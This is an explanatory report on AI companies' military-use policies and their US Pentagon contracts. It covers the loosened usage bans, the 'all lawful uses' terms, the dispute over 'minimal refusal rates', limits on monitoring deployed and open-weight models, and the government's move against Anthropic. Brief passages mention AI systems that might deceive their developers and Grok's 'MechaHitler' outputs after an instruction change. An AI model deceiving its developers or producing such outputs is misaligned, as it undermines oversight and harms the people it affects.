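All this conflicted with Meta's published rules. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* bans use related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and it still contained those words long after the blog post. The policy for Llama 4, which Meta released in 2025, contains them too, according to the copy held by ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences. Meta therefore wrote the ban into a new policy after it had begun making exceptions. The policy is still accurate for most users, but it omits the exemption for the armed forces of five countries.

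Other governments can ask for the same treatment. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites any "government agency" or "government partner" considering a prohibited use to write to the company, which reviews requests case by case. The FAQ gives no criteria comparable to Anthropic's.

Unlike ChatGPT and Claude, Llama has open weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Meta states that it cannot see what users put into a downloaded model or what comes out. A defence contractor could have downloaded Llama before November 2024, and Meta would probably not have known. The exception gave such companies legal permission to use it, which matters a great deal to a firm like Lockheed Martin but very little to a user who is not worried about breaking an American licence. Because agencies can run Llama on their own machines, Meta also has no technical way to check whether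 they keep to whatever terms it gave them.

### Google's promise not to build weapons

Google published AI principles in 2018 that listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies made or used chiefly "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. But Google said in the same document that it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

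On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that Google replaced it with a promise to develop AI responsibly, with "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". Google announced the new principles in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, that does not mention the deleted pledge. In the post, Google said it would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks".

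That test of benefits against risks was already in the 2018 text, where it applied to projects that carried a risk of harm but were not on the forbidden list. Without the list, Google weighs weapons projects the same way as any others. Its commitment to international law still rules out many uses and so preserves some protection for human rights. But most weapons are lawful, and the old pledge excluded them.

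In the blog post where it loosened its rules on military work, Google also announced a stronger version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the document that implements its Seoul promise. The new version added material on the theft of model weights and on AI systems that might deceive their developers.

In a letter to Google's chief executive dated 19 February, members of Congress asked why the company had dropped the limits and whether it was developing or had deployed any AI product that could count as a weapon (Senator Markey's office, *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions*, 2025). They asked for answers by 7 March.

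The table sets the four changes side by side.

| Company and date | Earlier wording | What changed | What the company announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Ban on "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | "Military and warfare" removed; ban on developing or using weapons kept | A clearer policy, with nothing about the deletion |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | General Usage Policy | Contracts can allow foreign intelligence analysis by selected agencies | The exception and the bans that remained, but not the agencies |
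| Meta, November 2024 | Ban on "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | Wording kept; US defence agencies and contractors exempt, along with those of four allies | The permission and the main contractors |
| Google, February 2025 | List of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and some surveillance | List removed; general principles added | The new principles, with nothing about the list |

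### The reasons the companies gave

Google and Meta justified their decisions by pointing to competition between countries. Google wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that "supports national security". Clegg argued that one open standard for AI would emerge whether or not the United States took part, as had happened with the Linux operating system, and that it should be American because China was investing heavily in its own. He also wrote that Meta owed something to the country where it had prospered. He placed responsibility for the dangers of military use on governments, writing that countries that use AI for national security must do so responsibly and lawfully. He cited an American-sponsored political declaration on military AI as evidence that they would.

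In 2024 Anthropic justified giving government agencies access to its models by citing specific benefits. Its announcement covers disaster response, public health and document review more than intelligence, and presents its most military example, early warning, as a way to allow time for diplomacy. By 2026 Amodei was describing AI as essential to defending democracies.

OpenAI has published the longest argument. In its principles, it argues that "accountable democratic institutions", not private companies or unaccountable regimes, should decide how governments use AI. It says democratic governments therefore need access to powerful AI, both to defend themselves and to learn enough to regulate it. It warns that if authoritarian states had the technology and democracies did not, the balance of power could shift against human rights and the rule of law. OpenAI concedes the main objection, that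 powerful AI in the hands of any government risks concentrating power, and proposes to help oversight bodies and courts keep up.

Much of this is persuasive to a reader who trusts the government in question. A company that refused all defence work would not stop armies from using AI, and it is reasonable for elected governments to decide how to defend their citizens. But the argument weakens the pledges, because a safety framework is meant to apply the same threshold to every user, while the case for defence work depends on the user being on the right side. OpenAI admits more openly than the others that this line is hard to draw. It says some important American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", and that in those cases it will give some weight to strategic alignment.

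Under the principles, little of the reasoning in individual cases will reach the public. OpenAI compares its method to common law, with decisions on particular projects building up into precedent. It promises to share these precedents "with the company", subject to legal and security obligations, but does not promise to publish them.

### The contracts of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon would pay for services as it ordered them, and in the following weeks an official would not say whether it had ordered any.

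The CDAO said that the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows" for "a variety of mission areas". Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the office did not name the missions. The office also said it was already providing commercial models to military commands through an Army platform and through systems such as Maven, which the military uses to analyse battlefield data.

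More detail emerged in September 2026, after The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers. The papers show that the four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Their purposes ranged from "warfighting" and automated decision-making to logistics and intelligence. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the prototypes became the basis of tools that the Pentagon now runs on classified networks.

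The papers describe a closer relationship than the sale of software. All four agreements contain a section on sharing information in both directions:

- **From the Pentagon:** the companies could receive test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies", and plans for the future adoption of AI.
- **From the companies:** the Pentagon would get feedback on its AI strategy, briefings on how well current models perform, and projections of what later ones might do. Google was also to report on how adversaries use AI.
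- **Joint work:** engineers and policy staff from the companies would take part in simulated crises with officials, and would run exercises to forecast the risks of coming models.

The phrase about "development / release" matters for the safety pledges. At Seoul, the companies kept the decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, with advice from their home governments. Under this contract, a customer's briefings on its missions can feed into the same process. The papers only permit this, and nothing in the released passages shows that a briefing changed a release. Still, this is the clearest documentary evidence so far that one contract can combine the state's roles as adviser and buyer.

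The risk forecasts could also improve safety, since an army that knows what a new model may do wrong can better avoid accidents. This is their stated purpose in the contracts. Khlaaf, by then chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that the companies have an interest in the result. She told The Intercept that their forecasts so far had offered little evidence and favoured speculative dangers, and that the public needed independent assessments.

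The language common to all four contracts refers to "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". An autonomous system might be an armed drone or a program that sorts maintenance requests. Readers have drawn stronger conclusions from the papers than the quoted passages support. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, saw engineers working with the military on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". She is more convincing on timing, noting that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed up to work on autonomous systems for the military well before they publicly drew red lines around autonomous weapons.

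The government withheld much of the material that would settle such questions. The Pentagon expanded the project through later amendments but redacted the descriptions of what they added, citing military secrecy and the companies' commercial confidentiality. An OpenAI amendment of 27 February 2026 has a "System Oversight" section that is entirely redacted. That amendment is part of the agreements on classified networks that OpenAI, Google and xAI reached after Anthropic refused one. The government has not yet handed over the equivalent documents from the other companies. OpenAI says its signed agreement contains the limits it has announced publicly. The other three companies gave The Intercept no comment.

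### Doubts about testing before the awards

The July 2025 announcement did not mention whether the Pentagon had tested the four companies' models first. When a reporter asked, an official said the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during the prototype work and was following "risk management practices". The official declined to elaborate, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

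Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the official had missed an easy opportunity to say, without revealing anything sensitive, that the Pentagon would work with the companies on testing and evaluation. Shanahan did not object to experiments with the models, but he worried about officers relying on them for intelligence assessments or operational plans, where a fabricated answer could have serious consequences. For those uses, he said, the government needed the companies' own test results and the ability to run tests itself.

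Khlaaf also said that testing for military use normally takes much longer than the awards had taken, and she doubted that the four models would meet the usual standard for critical military systems. She pointed out that the Pentagon had recently halved the office that oversees operational testing. She accepted that some research projects need no prior assessment, but argued that this did not apply here, because the CDAO had announced that the models would address "critical national security challenges". The Pentagon could answer that a prototype contract exists to find out whether something works, but experiments also carry risks. If the military trains a model further on sensitive data, an outsider may be able to extract some of that data from the model's answers.

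Shortly before the awards, an update to xAI's Grok, one of the four models, led the chatbot to praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler". After the award, xAI announced a line of products called Grok for Government. Khlaaf attributed Grok's behaviour to a change in the instructions xAI had given the model, and took it as evidence that a supplier could tilt a system's answers after the military had come to depend on it. The Pentagon made a related argument about Anthropic in 2026, citing the risk that the company could manipulate its software.

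OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond to DefenseScoop. Anthropic replied that it carried out "rigorous safety testing", cited an international certificate for its management of AI, and pointed to public rankings in which Claude resisted manipulation better than other models. These are reasonable signs of a careful company, but they concern the general product, and Anthropic did not describe any testing with or for the Pentagon. It added that it does not share its model weights, which limits how deeply the government could examine Claude independently.

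The awards cannot serve as evidence that the models were safe. The Pentagon did not claim that its own experts had approved them, though an observer might assume that an army would require this before buying. None of this shows that the models were unsafe for what the Pentagon did with them in 2025.

### Government versions

A company can also change the model itself for a state customer. Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025, when agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that the models could run in top-secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025). Anthropic had supplied Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir and Amazon Web Services since November 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

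Anthropic says its Claude Gov models differ from its public models in four ways. They understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages that matter to national security, interpret cybersecurity data better, and "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

The last change has an innocent reason. A public chatbot should be cautious when someone pastes in a document marked secret, because the document may be stolen, but the same caution makes the model useless to an analyst who is cleared to read it. Reducing these refusals need not make the model more likely to help with a weapon. But training a model to be less cautious about one subject may also affect how it treats others, so outsiders cannot tell how well Anthropic limited the change to classified material. The announcement includes no figures for refusals on other subjects.

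Anthropic said it tested Claude Gov as rigorously as its other models, without naming an outside evaluator. The announcement also gave no safety level for the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether they fell under the limit in Anthropic's intelligence exception. Researchers can check the company's claims about public Claude models by asking those models dangerous questions, but Anthropic restricts Claude Gov to people who work in classified environments. Officials with access can run their own tests, but they work for Anthropic's customer, the government.

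A contractor can also produce the government version of a model, as Scale AI did when it adapted Meta's Llama for national security missions. The original developer may never see the result, and Meta's tests of the original model cannot account for changes another company made afterwards. Scale AI signed the White House commitments in 2023, but the promise in those commitments to publish safety reports would not cover a model built for a military planning team.

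When OpenAI defended its Pentagon agreement in February 2026, it wrote that other laboratories had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It did not name them or offer evidence, and it had a commercial interest in the comparison. The Intercept's papers include two drafts in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI itself to keep refusals to a minimum. Both sides say the final contract does not include that provision.

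## What "all lawful uses" leaves to the Pentagon

In an AI strategy issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his officials to stop buying AI that came with the supplier's own rules on use (Department of War, 2026). The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had signed prototype contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI six months earlier. Hegseth wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary in charge of purchasing 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

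Anthropic's usage policy bars an officer from using the public version of Claude to help manage a battle, although managing a battle is legal. An "all lawful uses" contract permits it. Under such a contract, the supplier can no longer forbid a use because it thinks the use is wrong or the model is too unreliable. It can object only that the use is illegal, and the Pentagon's own lawyers judge legality first, often for operations the supplier cannot see.

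Anthropic's 2025 contract, by contrast, apparently included explicit bans on domestic mass surveillance and on using autonomous weapons without a human in the decision chain, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a blog post by thezvi that draws on public and private sources. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to give up those bans.

Where no statute applies, the Pentagon's own rules set the limits on use, and it can change them. The January strategy created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive non-statutory requirements, and told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to bring existing AI guidance into line. Hegseth also wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

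The argument for the standard is reasonable, but it works only if the law covers what AI makes possible. Suppliers' policies differ and change often, so they are a poor basis for planning a military operation. Governments, unlike software companies, also answer to courts and legislatures for their use of force. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has criticised most of these contracts, shares part of this concern. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, she called it worrying that private corporations make decisions in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations".

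### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, published extracts the next day, and added wording on surveillance on 2 March. The agreement allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI also announced three limits, which it calls red lines, but the contract language is narrower than the announcement.

| Limit as announced | What the published contract wording forbids | What it would still allow |
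|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | Intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data; "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | Surveillance of foreigners abroad; handling Americans' data that the Pentagon acquires without aiming at them |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Use to "independently direct" such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Ranking targets for a person who decides; directing weapons where no rule requires human control |
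| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over decisions that need a human's approval under the same authorities | Recommending a decision to a human; making decisions for which no rule requires approval |

The second and third limits are conditional. OpenAI's announcement gives "social credit" systems, which score people on their behaviour, as an example of a forbidden automated decision, but the published clause does not mention them. If the Pentagon used a model to score people in a process where no rule required an official's approval, it would cross the announced red line and still comply with the clause.

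The contract also requires intelligence work to follow the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches; the National Security Act of 1947; the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978; Executive Order 12333 on intelligence activities; and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The Pentagon may use the model for police work inside the United States only as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops for law enforcement, and other laws allow. These rules already bind the Pentagon, so listing them in the contract forbids nothing that was previously legal, but it gives OpenAI the right to treat a violation as a breach and end the contract.

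OpenAI says the contract will not be affected if the government later loosens its rules, because it refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". The extracts support this for one document, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites with its date of 25 January 2023. The clause on human control refers only to what "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires, without a date. Parts of the contract that OpenAI has not published may fix the date for this clause too.

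OpenAI relies at least as much on three practical safeguards.

- **Cloud-only deployment.** The model runs on servers and not on "edge devices", such as a computer inside a drone. The Pentagon therefore cannot install it on a weapon, but can use it for anything that works over a network connection.
- **Safety controls.** OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its filters and its model's refusals, and says it will not supply a version with the "guardrails off". This is the only published term that could stop a lawful request. But the extracts do not specify what the controls must block, so OpenAI could relax them without breaking the agreement or telling anyone outside.
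- **Cleared staff.** OpenAI engineers with security clearance help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop". The contract paper that The Intercept obtained allows the engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. They might notice misuse, but the published terms give them no power to stop an operation, and secrecy rules would prevent them from describing it in public.

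The Pentagon also assured OpenAI that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Because this excludes whole agencies, it is easier to apply than a limit on purposes. However, OpenAI paraphrases the assurance, which does not appear in the two clauses the company published on 2 March.

### Weapons and "appropriate" human judgment

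OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on what the Pentagon requires of itself. The main rule is the directive that the contract cites, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Designers must let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force, and the weapons must be rigorously tested. Those who authorise or operate them must act with care and obey the law of war, according to the department's summary. These rules don't require a person to approve each strike.

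Suppose a commander sends armed drones to a stretch of sea for six hours with orders to destroy any missile boat they find. The drones identify and attack boats without further human approval. The commander could argue that choosing the area, the type of target and the time limit was an appropriate level of judgment. If the Pentagon's lawyers agreed, its policy would require no more human control, and OpenAI's clause would not forbid a model from directing the attack.

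Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from its 2012 directive without clarifying it. The ambiguity is useful because a missile defence system, which may have seconds to react, needs a different amount of human control from an air strike planned over several days. But it also makes the phrase a poor boundary for a contract. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) finds that people do not even agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

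OpenAI replies that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because those need a model on the device. But as The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out, a drone could send what it sees to a model on a server and receive a targeting decision back. That would comply with the cloud-only rule without involving a person in the decision. An enemy can jam such a link, which makes the design unattractive for many missions, and OpenAI's filters might block the requests. These are good reasons to think the scenario is unlikely in the near future, but they depend on engineering and OpenAI's continued vigilance, and the contract itself offers less protection.

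Helping people choose targets is a more likely use. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report from March that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran. OpenAI's clause allows this as long as a person makes the decision, even if that person approves a long list of targets in a few minutes.

The directive also does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, or systems that are not weapons. An AI agent that breaks into foreign networks on its own therefore falls outside the rule on human judgment, so the directive would not trigger OpenAI's clause for cyber operations, the field where the company worried most about its Astra model. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic notes that the directive binds only the Pentagon and not the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad. An agreement between OpenAI and the CIA would need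 limits from some other source.

Pentagon policy also includes guidelines that officials do not always follow. OpenAI's agreement requires use consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and the Pentagon has had six principles for responsible AI since 2021. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least first steps towards following the principles, and that some projects were at an early stage. But four officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

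The survey covered only ten projects and did not assess OpenAI's models. The legal status of the principles matters more here. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that they come from a memo and are "not a department instruction", so it is doubtful that they count as the "Department policy" that triggers OpenAI's limits. As of February, the office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

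The Pentagon is building an organisation around these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth proposed the command in the autumn of 2026 and that an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for it by 2 December.

### Buying data on Americans

American law restricts how the government may search people, tap their phones or force companies to hand over records. It is much weaker on data the government buys. Phone apps and websites collect people's locations and browsing histories, and brokers sell this data to advertisers and other customers, which can include federal agencies.

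In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's past locations from a phone company. That case concerned records that investigators had compelled the company to provide, and the Court did not decide whether an agency may buy similar data. Amodei described the consequence in a CBS interview quoted by The Decoder, saying that the government could buy commercial datasets and analyse them with AI. He added, "That actually isn't illegal. It was just never useful before the era of AI." Reading several years of one person's movements is tedious, and few agencies have enough analysts to do it for a whole city, but a model can do it with little human labour.

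Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes a New York Times report that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wanted Anthropic to allow analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Michael said instead that Anthropic wanted to cut the Pentagon off from any public database, which would have damaged military readiness. The accounts differ on how much Anthropic tried to forbid, but in both the Pentagon wanted to keep access to data it could obtain without a warrant.

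OpenAI's original wording left this open. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", but a government lawyer could argue that data on sale to anyone is not private, or that monitoring under internal rules is not unconstrained. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, said the Pentagon had not asked for help with purchased bulk data and that the agreement did not permit it. His colleague Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, claimed the Pentagon had no legal authority to do this. Her claim is hard to reconcile with Michael's complaint, because a ban on something the Pentagon could not legally do would not have hurt readiness.

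The 2 March clauses are an improvement. They rule out intentional domestic surveillance and specify that this covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". If an analyst bought phone location data and fed it to the model to find out which Americans had attended a protest, the Pentagon would breach the agreement even if the purchase was legal. On this point, OpenAI obtained a stricter limit than existing law as Amodei described it.

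Some uses remain possible because the ban depends on intention. An intelligence unit might buy location data to follow the crews of foreign ships, and the dataset might also cover thousands of Americans who live near the same ports. The unit has not set out to track them, so analysing the whole dataset is probably allowed. The clauses do not require the Pentagon to remove the Americans' data first or forbid it to keep what the model finds about them. It is also unclear whether "identifiable" covers a dataset without names, even though a model could still identify people in it by where they sleep and work.

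Mulligan made a broader argument in OpenAI's defence, saying that critics could not consistently distrust the government's reading of the law and also believe that Anthropic's contractual bans would have held. She is right that a ban is of little use if the customer ignores it and the supplier cannot tell. But The Decoder replies that Anthropic wanted explicit exclusions because they leave less room for interpretation. A customer that wants to comply will interpret a vague rule in its own favour but follow a clear one as written. OpenAI's decision to add explicit wording three days after signing supports The Decoder's argument. Barak said that OpenAI was "not looking for loopholes" and conceded that he would have to see how the deal worked in practice.

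### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Once a contract allows every lawful use, the model's refusals are among the few controls the supplier has left. The public version of ChatGPT, for instance, refused The Intercept's request to prioritise targets for drone strikes.

In contract paper P00003, which expanded OpenAI's July 2025 prototype deal, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to keep refusals to a minimum. The paper lists work for OpenAI to deliver, including testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". It defines these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government both signed a separate document on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded P00003 that day.

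OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said that the paper was an early draft, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. However, The Intercept had asked the Pentagon only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft.

A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit confirmed that the paper was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that the paper might be a draft and promised a full explanation, but stopped answering questions. Days later, the lawyer said that the paper "was not the final version" and that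 the correct document would follow, but gave no definite date.

Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract. That would be true even if an earlier contract, since replaced, had contained it. Evans went further, saying that OpenAI had never accepted the phrase. The contract of 27 February could help settle the matter, but the government redacted all the text under the same heading on mission models.

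Khlaaf took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards". This may be right, but the Pentagon may have wanted only a model that refuses less often. Military analysts ask about weapons and attacks as part of their ordinary work, and a model that refuses most of their questions is useless to them. The paper does not describe the requests the Pentagon wanted the model to accept. On 28 February OpenAI wrote that it was "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work, which fits Evans's account but does not prove it.

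OpenAI had still not published the full contract when TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* summarised the dispute in mid-September. No later document resolving the question appears to have become public by early December.

### Eight companies on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon extended the standard to most of the large American suppliers. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. These companies may deploy their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use". The first version of the announcement left out Oracle, as the list Noury reported in Military Times shows. Oracle (2026) issued its own statement the same day, describing its agreement as "for lawful use".

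The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which hold information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7 networks, which hold more restricted material. Officials said the systems would serve warfighting, intelligence and administration, but Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the military would use them. The announcement measures success by the number of users, citing more than 1.3 million people who had used the unclassified GenAI.mil platform in five months.

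OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms it had received. Outsiders cannot check whether the others accepted them, but the agreements differ in some ways because the companies sell different things. According to TechSpot, Nvidia's agreement centres on its open Nemotron models, and Reflection is also working on open models, though it had not released one when it signed. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide the cloud infrastructure on which models run and also build their own AI.

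OpenAI says it can monitor its models in the cloud, but the developer of an open model cannot monitor a copy on the Pentagon's own machines. The Pentagon can also remove the model's refusals by training it further. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open models are safer because users can inspect them. Inspection helps the Pentagon find faults in a model, but it does not help outsiders learn how the Pentagon uses it.

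The Intercept's documents on Google and xAI contain no equivalent of OpenAI's redacted "System Oversight" section, but they do not include Google's and xAI's agreements on classified networks.

Several of the eight have said that the military will not use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to TechSpot, the Pentagon responded that such uses would be illegal and that companies should trust its oversight. It is doubtful that autonomous weapons would be illegal. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth on 6 July that no law prohibits the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war. She cited the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress on legal and policy questions (Warren, 2026).

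Warren asked for the full text of all eight contracts and an explanation of any differences between them. She asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies narrower language that it had refused Anthropic. On weapons, she asked how officials decide what level of human judgment is "appropriate", whether they plan to change the directive, and how they check targets that AI suggests. On surveillance, she asked whether the Pentagon uses AI to analyse purchased data and whether the contracts allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance".

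Warren set a deadline of 20 July. She also wrote to the heads of seven of the companies, according to MeriTalk's *Warren Seeks AI Contract Details From Pentagon, Tech Firms*. No answer from Hegseth appears to have become public by early December. He may have replied privately or in classified form, since she asked for unclassified answers only where practicable.

Congress could also require disclosure. In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed a bill that would direct the defense secretary to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

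## Anthropic's refusal and the government's response

The Pentagon admitted eight companies to its classified networks in May 2026, but not Anthropic, whose Claude models were already running there. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that act without human control. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and defence contractor. Two courts have since ruled on that response and reached opposite results on much the same facts.

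### What Anthropic allowed and what it refused

Anthropic's limits were narrower than the government's public statements suggested. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms that covered the Pentagon's use of Claude in January 2026 allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The surveillance ban protected only Americans. The weapons ban, as Amodei interpreted it, let officers use Claude to help choose targets if a person made the final decision. Anthropic's public page on exceptions does not mention offensive cyber operations.

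In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on surveillance and weapons. From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he said that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

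Anthropic could not enforce either limit by technical means. The public version of Claude has filters that detect harmful activity and can sometimes stop it. Claude Gov only records risk scores for prompts, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If an officer had made a request that broke the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from someone else. Claude might still have refused such a request because of its training, and that possibility became central to the litigation.

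### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

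Amodei replied in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he argued that AI could undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases, and that current technology could not safely handle some uses. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

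At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a military uniform manufacturer from using Claude even in its civilian business.

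The formal process came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. By then several agencies had cut off access to Claude. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two definitions

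Hegseth relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier, and each defines "supply chain risk" differently. Anthropic had to sue twice because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the second law.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
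| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

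A company might sell the army mapping software and tell it openly that the software is designed not to plot routes for a certain kind of mission. That company is hardly an "adversary" and has subverted nothing, so § 3252 would probably not apply. Whether § 4713 applies depends on whether "manipulate" includes openly designing a product to do less than the customer wants.

### Why the California court struck down one designation

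Judge Rita Lin found that § 3252 was aimed at covert acts and hacks, not open disagreement about contract terms. Congress had worried in 2010 about suppliers introducing counterfeit parts and malicious code. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

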